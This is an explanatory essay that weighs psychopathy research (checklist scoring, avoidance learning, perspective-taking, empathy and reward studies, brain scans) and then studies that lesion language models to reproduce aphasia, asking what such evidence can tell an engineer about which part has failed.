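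The best argument that the region sets something like a weight on social contact is that sociability varies with the number of copies. People with one copy of the whole region are drawn to strangers, those with two are ordinarily sociable, and those with three are prone to social phobia. But having either one copy or three increases anxiety, attention problems and intellectual disability, and an extra copy of Gtf2i alone did not make mice less sociable. A single weight would not produce this pattern. A change in copy number probably disturbs many processes at once, and social motivation may be one that happens to shift in opposite directions with deletion and duplication.

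When researchers raised the level of Gtf2i in the hippocampus of mice with the full deletion, the mice's sociability returned partway to normal. The hippocampus is essential for memory and navigation, and Byrnes counts it among the parts of the brain that learn. The partial recovery could equally mean that the mice had learned something different about other mice, or had failed to become bored with them, so it does not point to an innate drive.

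Dogs provide a hint that changes in this region can affect sociability without causing the rest of the syndrome. They are much friendlier to people than wolves are, and Chen and colleagues attribute this in part to differences in the structure of GTF2I and GTF2IRD1. If that is right, thousands of years of breeding for friendliness altered social behaviour through the same two genes. Breeders didn't need to know whether they were changing the animals' pleasure in company, their fear of people or how long they looked at a face, but an engineer would need to know.

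## Psychopathy: group comparisons without a lesion

Geneticists can list the genes deleted in Williams syndrome, and a scan shows where S.M. lost tissue, but no comparable deletion or lesion is known in psychopathy. Researchers identify psychopathy by adding up ratings of a person's traits and past behaviour. They then compare high scorers with low scorers, or test whether another measure correlates with the score. Researchers who find a group difference may say that psychopathic people "lack" an ability, but they have measured only a difference between two averages.

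### How researchers score psychopathy

The standard instrument is Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, the twenty-item list that Berg's two clusters come from. A trained rater interviews the person, reads his file and scores each item 0, 1 or 2, so totals run from 0 to 40. Researchers call the emotional detachment cluster Factor 1 and the antisocial cluster Factor 2.

Studies use different cut-off scores for psychopathy. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, required a score of at least 30 for their high group and classed men who scored 21 to 29 as intermediate. De Brito, Viding and colleagues (2013), in *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*, used the European cut-off of 25. Their psychopathic offenders averaged 28.3, a score that Decety, Chen and colleagues would have classed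 as intermediate.

Outside prisons, researchers mostly use questionnaires on which people rate their own callousness and impulsiveness. These questionnaires don't all measure the same thing. Song, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* that one of them includes boldness, which the checklist does not assess directly. Some psychologists also want to remove antisocial behaviour from the score, because they regard it as a consequence of the personality rather than part of it.

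### Learning which numbers lose points

Berg's claim that psychopathic people learn poorly from punishment relies on a computer game. *Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy* (Blair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2004) reports giving this game to 19 psychopathic people and 21 others. Numbers appear on a screen one at a time, and the player can press a button or do nothing. Pressing for some numbers wins 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points, and pressing for others loses one of those amounts. Nobody tells the player which numbers are which. Pressing for a losing number is called a passive avoidance error, because the player could have avoided the loss by doing nothing.

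The psychopathic players made more of these errors. Both groups responded to reward size, but only the comparison group responded to loss size. With groups this small, a simple comparison reaches significance only if the observed gap is at least about 0.64 standard deviations, so a modest true difference would be either missed or overestimated.

De Brito and colleagues repeated the game with 17 violent offenders who met their cut-off for psychopathy, 28 violent offenders who did not, and 21 men with no criminal record. They expected the psychopathic offenders to make the most errors, but the two groups of offenders did not differ. Both tended to make more errors than the non-offenders. Group membership accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in errors, and the result narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06). The size of the losses made no difference in any group, including the non-offenders.

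So poor learning may be common among violent offenders in general, or may come from something that often goes with a violent life. Among the offenders without psychopathy, 39 per cent had been dependent on alcohol, compared with 27 per cent of the psychopathic offenders and 6 per cent of the non-offenders. Both groups of offenders also did worse than the non-offenders at repeating digits backwards, though only the psychopathic group's difference was clearly significant. A player who cannot keep eight numbers in mind will make errors even if he strongly dislikes losing. But groups of 17 and 28 men are too small to rule out a moderate difference between psychopathic and other offenders.

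Even a reliable difference in errors would leave its cause open. Suppose that a player starts by expecting any number to be worth 100 points. After each loss that he registers, his expectation moves part of the way towards what the loss felt like, and he stops pressing once it reaches zero or less. An ordinary player feels a 700-point loss in full and moves 20 per cent of the way. One loss takes him from 100 to 100 − 0.2 × 800 = −60, and he stops. Other players differ from him in one respect each:

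| Player | What differs | Errors on a number that loses 700 | Errors on a number that loses 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Feels losses weakly | a loss of 700 feels like 150 | 3 | 1 |
| Learns slowly | moves only 5% of the way | 3 | 1 |
| Overlooks losses | registers every third loss | 3 | 3 |

Three different faults produce the same score on a number that loses 700 points. In a machine, they would correspond to the size of a penalty, the learning rate and the control of attention. Larger losses help only players who notice them, so Blair's finding that the size of a loss made no difference to psychopathic players fits inattention. It also fits complete indifference to losing.

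### Seeing what another person sees

The experiment behind Berg's other deficit also used a computer. In *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018) showed prisoners a room with dots on its walls and a figure facing one wall. The figure wore a prison uniform, according to Neuroscience News' *Psychopaths' Disregard for Others is Not Automatic*. Of the 106 men, 22 were psychopathic, 28 clearly were not and the rest fell between, according to an article in The Atlantic that the Genetic Literacy Project quotes.

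Suppose there are two dots on the wall in front of the figure and one behind it, so the prisoner can see three dots and the figure only two. Most people report their own count more slowly when the two numbers differ, but psychopathic prisoners did not show this interference. The men with the least interference tended to have more assault charges. When asked to report the figure's view, the psychopathic men could do so, and their own view interfered as much as it did for other prisoners.

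An unusual strength of this result is that the psychopathic men were less distracted, whereas tiredness, low intelligence or lack of effort should have made them perform worse. But a general ability to ignore distractions, whether people or flashing lights, would produce the same result.

The task itself is also in dispute. An arrow in place of the figure slows people down in much the same way, so the interference may come from following a direction and have nothing to do with other minds. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* also disputes that the task shows automatic perspective-taking. In 2020, Jones and Waller knew of only one study that had used the task to investigate psychopathy. In *Investigating the Operationalization of Spontaneous Perspective-Taking*, they designed a version in which each volunteer sees only arrows or only figures, since seeing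 one might change the response to the other. If psychopathic traits also reduced interference from arrows, the prisoners' result would be weak evidence about perspective-taking.

Deliberate perspective-taking is not clearly intact either. Song and colleagues pooled 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with more psychopathic traits did worse on tests of understanding what others think, feel or intend. The link was stronger for interpersonal and emotional traits than for impulsive and antisocial ones. Byrnes's point about sociopaths who handle people well still holds, because one clear case is enough to support it, but such people may not be typical.

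The same finding weakens a reported double dissociation between psychopathic and autistic traits. In *Dissecting empathy* (2013), Patricia Lockwood and colleagues tested 110 volunteers on sharing other people's feelings and on working out what others think. According to *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, volunteers with more psychopathic traits shared feelings less but were no worse at working out thoughts. Volunteers with more autistic traits showed the reverse. Each half of this pattern depends on finding no relation between two measures. A study of 110 people will miss a true correlation of 0.2 nearly half the time, and the much larger pool of studies did find a relation between psychopathic traits and understanding others' minds.

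### Deficits that depend on attention

Rothemund and colleagues (2012) describe two rival theories of psychopathy. The psychologist Joseph Newman proposed that psychopathic people focus so narrowly on what they are doing that they miss other information, including threats. Blair proposed an emotional deficit, in which the amygdala and parts of the frontal cortex respond weakly to things that matter, while the person can still reason about what leads to what.

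Newman and David Kosson had already reported a result that fits the attention theory, in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders* (1986). They had sixty white male prisoners play a game similar to Blair's for money. When the men could both win and lose money, the psychopathic players made more avoidance errors than the others. When the men could only lose money, the two groups did equally well. Someone who could not learn from punishment should have done worse in both versions. The chance of winning may have held the psychopathic players' attention, or they may have wanted the money more than the other men did.

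In later experiments, Newman and the psychologist Arielle Baskin-Sommers measured fear through blinking, since people blink harder at a sudden noise when they are afraid. Prisoners watched coloured letters on a screen, and the colour showed whether an electric shock might follow. When the task was to report the colour, psychopathic men blinked about as hard as other prisoners. When the task was to report something else about the letter, such as whether it was a capital, their fear response was weaker than other prisoners'. A 2011 follow-up found this weaker response only when the men were already focused on the other task before the sign of danger appeared.

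These men could feel threatened by the signal, and they lost the response only when they were busy with something else. S.M. resembled them in one respect, since she recognised fearful faces once the researchers told her to look at the eyes.

Blair's side can reasonably reply that threats normally attract attention without any instruction because they matter to people. If a threat fails to interrupt a psychopathic man, it may be because it matters less to him, and an instruction to attend directs his attention as emotion would in other people. On this view, the attention deficit is a symptom of the emotional one. The startle experiments cannot distinguish the two theories, because both predict a normal response when the man is already attending to the threat.

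Other tests have not settled which theory of psychopathy is right, and neither have computer models of learning. The first study in *Approach and avoidance* (1997), by Arnett, Smith and Newman, best supported either narrow attention or an unusually strong response to reward in psychopathic offenders with low anxiety, but the second did not clearly support any of the theories. *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy* describes one model that reproduces offenders' performance by weakening the link between a stimulus and its punishment, and another that uses attention to correctly predict a different result.

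Narrow attention might also explain the dot-counting result, since the figure in the room is irrelevant to a man who only has to count the dots he sees. According to Zeier, Baskin-Sommers and colleagues, psychopathic people rarely do badly on tests of ignoring distractions, and those with low anxiety sometimes do better than other prisoners. If so, Berg's two deficits may both come from narrow attention rather than from a weak response to punishment or a weak grasp of other minds.

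### Responses to other people's pain

Concern for others is closer to what a designer wants to copy than fear of shocks or dots on a wall. Many of the same brain regions respond when people feel pain and when they see someone else in pain. In 2013 Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues showed psychopathic offenders and a comparison group videos of people being hurt. These regions responded less in the offenders. When the researchers asked both groups to try to empathise with the people in the videos, the offenders' response rose to nearly the comparison group's level, according to Scientific American's *Empathy as a choice part 2*.

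A man who tries to feel what a victim feels might imagine his own body being hurt, so his scan could look normal even though he has no feeling for the victim. The obvious conclusion, that the offenders could feel for the victim but did so only when asked, may therefore be wrong.

Decety and colleagues showed pictures of injuries to 121 prisoners, 37 of whom scored at least 30, and asked them to imagine the injuries happening either to themselves or to someone else. The highest scorers' brain activity was typical when they imagined their own injury but atypical when they imagined another person's. When imagining another person's injury, men with higher Factor 1 scores responded less in the amygdala and the insula, a region involved in feeling pain. *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* reports a similar pattern in 100 female students. Those who rated themselves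 as more callous had a weaker electrical response to pictures of injuries when they imagined another person, but not when they imagined themselves.

Instruction therefore restores a normal-looking response in some experiments but not in others, and the wording may matter. "Imagine this happening to someone else" specifies a method, which "feel with this person" leaves open. Whether a compulsory perspective-taking step of the kind Berg proposed could help a machine depends on this difference, since the step does little for a machine that does not mind other people's pain.

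### Pleasure in cruelty

In the same experiment, men with high psychopathy scores had more activity in the ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward system, when they imagined other people in pain. *Different patterns of connectivity between brain regions involved in empathic arousal* (2025), a lay summary from Aftermath, a foundation for victims of psychopathic people, mentions the possibility that some people with psychopathy find others' pain rewarding. The activity alone is weak evidence for this, because the ventral striatum also responds to surprising or important events that are not pleasant.

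In *Inverted Social Reward*, Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014) gave 505 online volunteers a psychopathy questionnaire and another about which social experiences they enjoy, with statements such as "I enjoy embarrassing others". They then gave both questionnaires to 110 men recruited through a London university.

| Correlation of the total psychopathy score with enjoying … | 505 online volunteers | 110 men in London |
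|---|---|---|
| being cruel or using others | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| being kind and fair | −0.45 | −0.19 (not significant) |
| admiration | 0.05 | 0.12 (not significant) |

Foulkes and colleagues call this an inverted pattern, in which cruelty is enjoyable and kindness is not. A correlation cannot show that, because it measures how ratings change with the psychopathy score, not how high or low those ratings are. Suppose the average person rates the pleasure of kindness at 6 on the questionnaire's seven-point scale and the pleasure of cruelty at 2, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. Someone two standard deviations above average on psychopathy would be expected to rate kindness at 6 − 0.45 × 2 = 5.1 and cruelty at 2 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.4. This person would still enjoy kindness and, on balance, deny enjoying cruelty.

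Overlap between the questionnaires also inflates the largest correlations. A psychopathy questionnaire asks whether people manipulate others and don't care about their feelings, and the pleasure questionnaire asks whether they enjoy doing so. As Foulkes and colleagues point out, people who enjoy cruelty may enjoy the power it gives them, not the victim's pain. A designer who treated the finding as a sympathy term with a minus sign would be assuming that they enjoy the pain.

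If low arousal weakens all social rewards together, as Byrnes's theory of psychopathy suggests, people with high scores should care less about being admired as well as about being kind. But in the larger sample, they cared just as much about admiration as anyone else. Byrnes could reply that manipulators may like admiration for what it gets them. In a reaction-time game, the London men with more manipulative traits responded relatively faster for a Facebook "Like" symbol than for a pound sign, but when Foulkes and colleagues analyzed each symbol separately, these men were not reliably faster for the Like or slower for the pound. The men also could not exchange their points for anything, so they were working only for symbols of rewards.

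### Four readings of missing concern

A designer could read all this evidence in at least four ways. Suppose that a person's reward for an act includes

*a* × *w* × (how the other person feels)

where *w* is how much other people's feelings count and *a* is 1 if the person takes them into account at that moment and 0 if not. Let the victim's feelings be −0.8.

| Reading | *w* | Reward from the victim's distress, unprompted | The same, when told to consider the victim |
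|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concern | 0.5 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| The term is missing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The term is weak | 0.1 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Its sign is reversed | −0.5 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| The term is intact but not consulted | 0.5 | 0 | −0.40 |

An engineer would need a different precaution under each reading. If psychopathic people lack the term, she has to remember to include it. If theirs is weak, she has to get the weight right, which is harder because no study of offenders shows what weight a machine would need. If the sign is reversed, she has to look for anything in training that could make another's distress rewarding. If the term is intact but psychopathic people don't consult it, she could write the term perfectly and still build a callous machine, unless something makes the machine think about people while it plans.

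Meffert's result supports the intact reading, and the startle experiments support a similar idea about fear. Foulkes's questionnaires suggest a reversed sign in some people, with the reservations above. A weak term would fit most of the small average differences. Nobody has good evidence that the term is missing rather than very weak, because an experiment that finds no response can't rule out one too small to detect.

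Experiments could separate these readings better by giving each man some money and letting him spend part of it to spare a stranger electric shocks. If he lacks concern, he will pay nothing, however strong the shock. If his concern is weak, he will pay a little, and more to prevent a stronger shock. Some men might pay to see the stranger shocked. A man whose concern is intact but doesn't normally affect his choices should start paying normal amounts once he has to describe what the stranger is feeling, though a man might also do so just to please the experimenter.

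Researchers would have to look at each man's choices separately. If ten men have a *w* of 0.5 and ten have a *w* of −0.5, their average is zero, and a group comparison would lead researchers to infer that the term is missing, although all twenty men have it. Caramazza's warning about averaging patients applies even more strongly here, because these men do not share a lesion.

One fault can also lead to another as a person grows up, if Byrnes is right that people who get little out of perspective-taking never make a habit of it. An experimenter who tested a thirty-year-old man with a weak *w* would find that he does not consult his concern, and might miss that the concern was weak to begin with. An engineer could learn from his case how a machine can end up, but not which setting to change at the start.

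### Evidence from brain scans

If psychopathy came from one faulty part, scans of many psychopathic people should repeatedly show an abnormality in the same place. The amygdala was the leading candidate, because Blair's theory and the comparison with S.M. led researchers to expect too little activity there. Deming and Koenigs (2020), in *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, combined 25 studies of brain activity during tasks and instead found that psychopathy was associated with more activity in a region that includes the amygdala. It was also associated with more activity in several midline regions that are usually most active when people are not concentrating on an outside task, and with less activity in part of the anterior cingulate cortex.

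This does not prove that the amygdala is overactive in psychopathy. The 25 studies used many different tasks, and a region could respond too little to a frightened face and too much to something else. The method also combines the locations of reported differences, so studies that found no difference contribute nothing. Lenzen, Donges and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*, found similar general effects, along with others in the midbrain and parietal cortex that might be specific to moral judgement, but they call their analysis exploratory and its findings preliminary.

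Some scans support the attention theory. PsyPost reports on a study of 168 prisoners who listened to sounds and pressed a button whenever they heard a particular high tone. The task had no emotional content, yet men with more psychopathic traits had abnormal activity in several regions involved in attention. Many of these regions are the midline ones that Deming and Koenigs found.

Reviews can also distort the evidence about the size and shape of brain regions. *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* (Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021) compared reviews with the studies they covered and found that null results made up a significantly smaller share of the findings cited in the reviews than of those reported in the original studies. Suppose twenty studies measure the amygdala. Four find it smaller in psychopathic people, one finds it larger and fifteen find no difference.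 A review that discusses only the first four will describe a consistent abnormality, even if it quotes each of them accurately. This would most mislead readers who are likely to rely on reviews, such as AI researchers.

More recent work has not traced psychopathy to one damaged brain region. Pieperhoff, Hofhansel and colleagues (2025), in *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy*, found smaller volumes in several regions, mostly in men with high scores for the impulsive and antisocial traits of Factor 2. The links with Factor 1, which covers the callousness that interests a designer, were weaker and less consistent. The smaller volumes could also result from years of drug use, head injuries or prison, all of which are common among men with high Factor 2 scores.

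### Whether the category holds together

The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, one of Jalava's co-authors, argues that psychologists should give up the diagnosis. Cooperman (2026) summarises his book *Psychopathy Unmasked* in *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*. Larsen writes that experiments have refuted or failed to support "virtually every single claim about psychopathy". On his reading, people with the diagnosis do as well as anyone else on tests of empathy, and measurements of their heart rate, skin and brain activity do not show the shallow emotions that the checklist describes. He also thinks that the murderer Ted Bundy, the supposed textbook case, was socially awkward rather than charming, and had delusions, violent sexual urges and a drug problem.

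De Brito's results support him, since the psychopathic men did not differ from the other violent men on any task. But his claim that there are no differences is too strong. Song's finding about understanding other minds counts against it, and *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (2019), which combined twelve studies of 1,112 male offenders, found a correlation of −0.22 between Factor 1 and responses to threat. Cooperman wonders whether the tests are too simple, and whether people with the strongest psychopathic traits are willing to be tested and to answer honestly.

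The correlation between Factor 1 and response to threat is real but small. A man one standard deviation above average on Factor 1 would, on average, respond to threat 0.22 standard deviations less than the average offender. About four in ten such men would still respond more strongly than the average offender, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that high scorers lack a part that other people have. The correlation was almost exactly zero for Factor 2 and only −0.05 for the total score. Studies that compare people only by total score can therefore miss a difference associated with Factor 1.

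Two people can also reach the same total in different ways. With twenty items scored 0, 1 or 2, there are about 14 million ways to score 30 or more. Four of the items cover remorse, empathy, depth of emotion and taking responsibility. Someone who scored 0 on those four and 2 on everything else would total 32 and be diagnosed with psychopathy despite having ordinary concern for others. Such a person is unlikely, because the traits tend to occur together, but less extreme mixtures are common. According to *Psychopathy Subgroups*, researchers generally agree that people with psychopathic traits are a mixed group but disagree about what the subgroups are.

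Similar conduct can come from opposite causes. De Brito and colleagues describe a theory in which violent men without psychopathy lash out because they are too sensitive to threat, while psychopathic men harm people because they are not sensitive enough. According to *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information*, trouble avoiding punished responses appears mainly in psychopathic people with low anxiety and much less in those with high anxiety, although both groups may have the same psychopathy score.

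Defenders of the diagnosis may reply that a score can be useful even if it has no single cause. High blood pressure has many causes, and doctors still measure it because it predicts strokes. Psychopathy scores also predict violence, but this is less impressive than it seems because the checklist already counts a person's antisocial record. This defence is reasonable for a prison deciding whom to supervise closely. But an engineer wants to know which part failed, and a psychopathy score does not show that, just as a blood pressure reading does not show whether the problem is in the kidneys or the arteries.

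## Damaging trained language models

A language model is a network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Unlike with a psychopathic man's brain, researchers can switch off part of the model, watch how its behaviour changes, and switch the part back on. Nobody designed these models to imitate patients, so they are a tougher test of the neuropsychologist's inference than the small reading and past-tense networks of earlier decades. Since 2025, several teams have tried to give them aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. If an artificial system broke down in the same ways as a person, clinical findings might be a fair guide to its parts.

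### How to make the lesion

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The layers pass along a list of numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward network, which processes each word separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each word.

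An experimenter can damage any of these parts by setting the output of a neuron, head or expert to zero, replacing its weights (the strengths of its connections) with random numbers, or adding noise to the weights. She can also remove a direction, which is a pattern across the activations that correlates with some property of the text. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the activations (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). The same arithmetic applies to real activations, which have thousands of numbers.

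An experimenter can damage only the parts of a language model she chooses, repeat the damage on identical copies, undo it by restoring the weights, and compare the model's performance before and after. Stroke damage follows the arteries and cannot be repeated, and there are usually no earlier test scores to compare against. Universality, the assumption that all subjects share the same cognitive architecture, holds for the copies because they are identical. Unlike a patient's brain, a damaged model does not reorganise unless someone retrains it.

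Even an exact lesion can have unintended effects. Suppose an attention head's output normally varies between 4 and 6. Setting it to zero gives the rest of the network an input that never occurred in training, so some of the resulting errors may come from the unfamiliar input and not from the loss of the head's information. Setting the output to its average, 5, removes the information with less disturbance.

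### Reports of recognisable syndromes

The classic contrast is between two types of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and drop grammatical words, but understand fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently, but make little sense and understand poorly. Many textbooks present this as evidence that separate parts handle grammar and meaning.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, looked for the same contrast in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 layers of 64 experts. They overwrote one expert at a time with random weights and measured the effect on two tests. The meaning test compares the model's ratings of how similar two sentences are with people's ratings. The grammar test measures how often the model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. They then damaged the experts that had mattered most for each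 test. Damaging the top 10 per cent for meaning reduced the correlation with people's ratings from 0.57 to 0.11, and damaging the top 10 per cent for grammar reduced accuracy from 75 to 57 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

They also asked the damaged models how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, a question clinicians ask patients. The model with damage to its meaning experts wrote fluently about "the process of a process", which resembles Wernicke's aphasia. The model with damage to its grammar experts got stuck on the word "classic", which they compared to Broca's aphasia.

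Wang and colleagues partly created the split between grammar and meaning themselves. Four experts were among the 15 most important for both tests, and the researchers left these out of the larger lesions to make the impairments more specific. This resembles excluding patients with mixed deficits. Disabling any one of 1,020 of the 1,024 experts also lowered the grammar score, usually very slightly, which is not what we would expect if the model had a separate grammar component.

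A later study by an overlapping team, *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), used a clinical scale. The team trained copies of OLMoE, and of OLMo, a similar model without experts, on transcripts of patients with each type of aphasia. They identified the experts or groups of neurons that contributed most to this learning and disabled up to 2 per cent of them. They then gave the models the items of the Western Aphasia Battery that work as text. This standard clinical test is scored out of 100, and a score below 93.8 counts as aphasia.

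Scores fell as the lesions grew, and fell further than after random lesions of the same size. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions soon did more harm than the Broca lesions, while in OLMo the two did about equal harm. But the intact models scored only 93.97 to 94.82, so a tiny loss was enough to produce a "diagnosis". A total score also measures only how severe an impairment is, so the evidence that the two lesions caused different kinds of impairment comes mainly from examples, such as the Broca version of OLMoE answering "How are you today?" with little more than "Yes".

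### Matching individual patients

*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compares models with individual patients on a simpler task, naming pictures. The researchers gave LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes images as well as text, the 175 pictures of the Philadelphia Naming Test. They added noise to one of the model's 40 layers at a time, varying how much of the layer they disturbed and how strongly. The noise was often strong enough to reverse the sign of a weight. They sorted the answers into the seven categories that clinicians use. For a picture of a butterfly, "moth" is a semantic error, "buttercup" is a formal error because it is similar only in sound, and "flitterfly" is a neologism, an invented word.

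Yang and colleagues could choose from 4,000 damage settings for each of 278 patients. For 79.5 per cent of patients, they found a setting that reproduced the patient's mixture of answers in all seven categories, within the range by which people's scores vary on retesting. For 97.8 per cent, they found one that matched at least six. Having so many settings made matches easier to find, but simulations showed that chance overlap in the separate categories could not explain them, so the model does produce realistic mixtures. A match still shows only that some kind of damage yields the same mixture of errors as the patient's stroke. When they disturbed only the units that responded most during naming, the share of good matches changed by about one percentage point, so the matches do not identify a part that specialises in naming.

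The model rarely made formal errors, but the patients made them on about 20 of 175 pictures on average. Apart from giving no answer, this was their most common kind of wrong answer.

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, linked the same model's errors to places in the brain. They used patients' scans to build a formula that predicts the location of a stroke from a person's errors, then applied it to the damaged model's errors. In 67 per cent of the picture-naming conditions and 68.3 per cent of the sentence-completion conditions, the predicted stroke resembled the real strokes of the five patients with the most similar errors more closely than expected by chance.

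This result depends more on the patients than on the model. Suppose the damaged model makes mostly semantic errors. The formula then predicts the stroke that patients with mostly semantic errors tend to have, and the researchers compare this prediction with the strokes of five such patients. If the formula works for people, the two should agree whatever caused the model's errors, as long as the model produces mixtures of errors that people also produce. Fridriksson and colleagues warn that such agreement does not imply a shared mechanism.

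### Symptoms that combine differently

In May 2026, Roll, Kries and colleagues at Stanford published *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, which tested the same idea without first selecting the lesions most likely to resemble a syndrome. They used five models with about a billion weights each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each layer has four sets of attention weights and three sets of feed-forward weights. The team zeroed 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the weights in one set and collected 112,426 answers. They scored the answers with the Text Aphasia Battery, a test designed for text alone, in which another language model checks each answer for 21 possible symptoms. They scored 6,000 human texts the same way, a sixth of them from healthy speakers.

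| Symptom | Human texts | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

Every symptom appeared in the models, but in different proportions and combinations than in people. The combinations matter more, because a syndrome is a set of symptoms that tend to occur together. In a smaller sample that speech therapists scored, 33 pairs of symptoms were at least modestly correlated in people, but only three were in the models. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted a classic syndrome, and none of the 255 model texts did.

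Roll and colleagues conclude that aphasia syndromes reflect contingent features of how the human brain is organised, and do not follow from the structure of language itself. A single language system that does not develop these syndromes when damaged is enough to refute the claim that damage to any language system would produce them, but we cannot tell from it which human feature is responsible. That feature might be the layout of the brain, or the need to speak aloud in real time, whereas a model only writes.

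Part of the contrast also depends on the method, because the models always chose the most probable next word, which encourages loops. When they chose words more randomly, the resemblance between human and model combinations of symptoms became less reliable. The differences between the effects of damaging different components and layers were fairly stable, however. Across all three model families, attention lesions impaired the sound and fluency of the language relatively more, while feed-forward lesions made it vaguer and more formulaic. Damage to early layers caused most of the trouble with grammar and meaning, and damage beyond about 70 per cent of the depth had almost no effect. Neither the division by component nor the division by depth corresponds to the one between Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia.

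These findings contradict the earlier reports less than they seem to. Roll and colleagues looked for lesions whose effects resembled a human syndrome and found some. Researchers who start from patients' transcripts will tend to find such lesions too.

### Circuits that serve both syndromes

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for damage that would make a model's output resemble a chosen type of aphasia. The study asked 11 models from four families to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. The researchers first trained a classifier to recognise healthy speech, three groups of aphasia, and "model scrambles", the stray brackets and loops that no patient produces. An algorithm then switched off attention heads, most promising first, until the classifier gave the desired diagnosis a probability above one half, and restored any heads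 whose removal turned out to be unnecessary.

The search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts, including 15 of 22 for Broca's aphasia and 17 of 22 for Wernicke's. In the first seven models, experts agreed with the classifier on 90 per cent of the damaged models' answers. In one model, switching off 101 attention heads reduced a fluent retelling of Cinderella to a few broken phrases, though the model still answered that it knew the story. The researchers describe the sets of heads as discrete circuits for particular language functions.

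Their further tests make that description hard to accept. In the same model and task, a Broca lesion and a Wernicke lesion typically shared 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller of the two, about three times as many as expected by chance. When removing a head made an answer more like Broca's aphasia, it usually made the answer more like Wernicke's too. Above all, the type of aphasia did not carry over to other questions, whereas a patient with Broca's aphasia has it whatever the topic. The damaged models did worse on new prompts, typically getting 4 of 15 short questions right instead of 8.5, but they showed the intended type in only one of 184 answers. The lesions had caused general damage that happened to look like a particular syndrome on one question.

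The researchers had more success adding a direction than removing heads. The direction was the average difference between a model's activations on patients' transcripts and on healthy people's. Adding the Broca direction to an intact model produced Broca-like answers on both tasks in all 11 models, according to the classifier. On new prompts, experts still recognised the intended type in about two thirds of the answers that were not scrambles. But a direction computed from patients' transcripts may only make the model imitate how patients talk, as an actor with a healthy brain can. That would show that the model has learned about Broca's aphasia, not that it has a part whose loss causes it. The Broca and Wernicke directions were also nearly parallel, so the two types shared most of their pattern even with this method.

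### Reasoning from a part the model lacks

Another proposal uses the rarity of formal errors as evidence. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) start with something they know a language model lacks and predict which human errors it should therefore fail to reproduce, an approach they call computational architectural dissociation.

One theory holds that a person names things in two stages, first selecting a word by its meaning and then assembling its sounds. LLaVA selects words but never assembles sounds, because it writes chunks of letters. If the stages are separate, the damaged model should fail on the same pictures as patients when the errors arise in selecting a word, but not when they arise in assembling sounds. Yang and colleagues tested this with 88 patients and about 37 million naming attempts by the damaged model. For each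 type of answer, they correlated the patients' rate with the model's rate across the 175 pictures.

| Type of answer | Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Match | 0.50 |
| Semantic, mixed or unrelated error | Match | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| Invented word that sounds like the target | Uncertain | 0.35 |
| No answer | Uncertain | 0.42 |
| Formal error | No match | 0.11 |
| Invented word unlike the target | No match | 0.08 |

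The method has an advantage over lesions because the missing part is completely removed and its location is known. Yang and colleagues also derived their predictions from the model's design, and the results could have refuted them. The model's answers were almost identical in the two halves of the runs, so random noise does not explain the two low correlations.

But the matches are weaker evidence than the pattern suggests. Stethoscopes and microscopes are hard to name for both patients and the model, and a word's rarity could explain that without any shared process. Yang and colleagues accept that this may be why errors that were similar-sounding invented words matched, although the theory places those errors in a stage the model lacks. The mismatches are also incomplete. With noise in layer 19 alone, the correlation for formal errors reached 0.27, which is unlikely to be chance with 175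 pictures, even for the best of 40 layers. English spelling follows sound closely enough that a model trained on text may pick up some of what Yang and colleagues assume it lacks.

An engineer could apply the same reasoning to social motives. If an agent known to have no reward for other people's happiness still showed some pattern of human kindness, that pattern would not require such a reward.

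### Controls for a sound claim

A claim that some part of a model serves a particular ability needs a comparison with other damage. The obvious one is a random lesion of equal size, which Wang and colleagues used in their study of the Western Aphasia Battery. It shows that the chosen parts matter more than average. It does not show that they matter for one ability in particular, as these invented scores illustrate:

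| Lesion | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 |
| 2% of units, chosen for meaning | 50 | 54 |
| 2% of units, at random | 86 | 86 |
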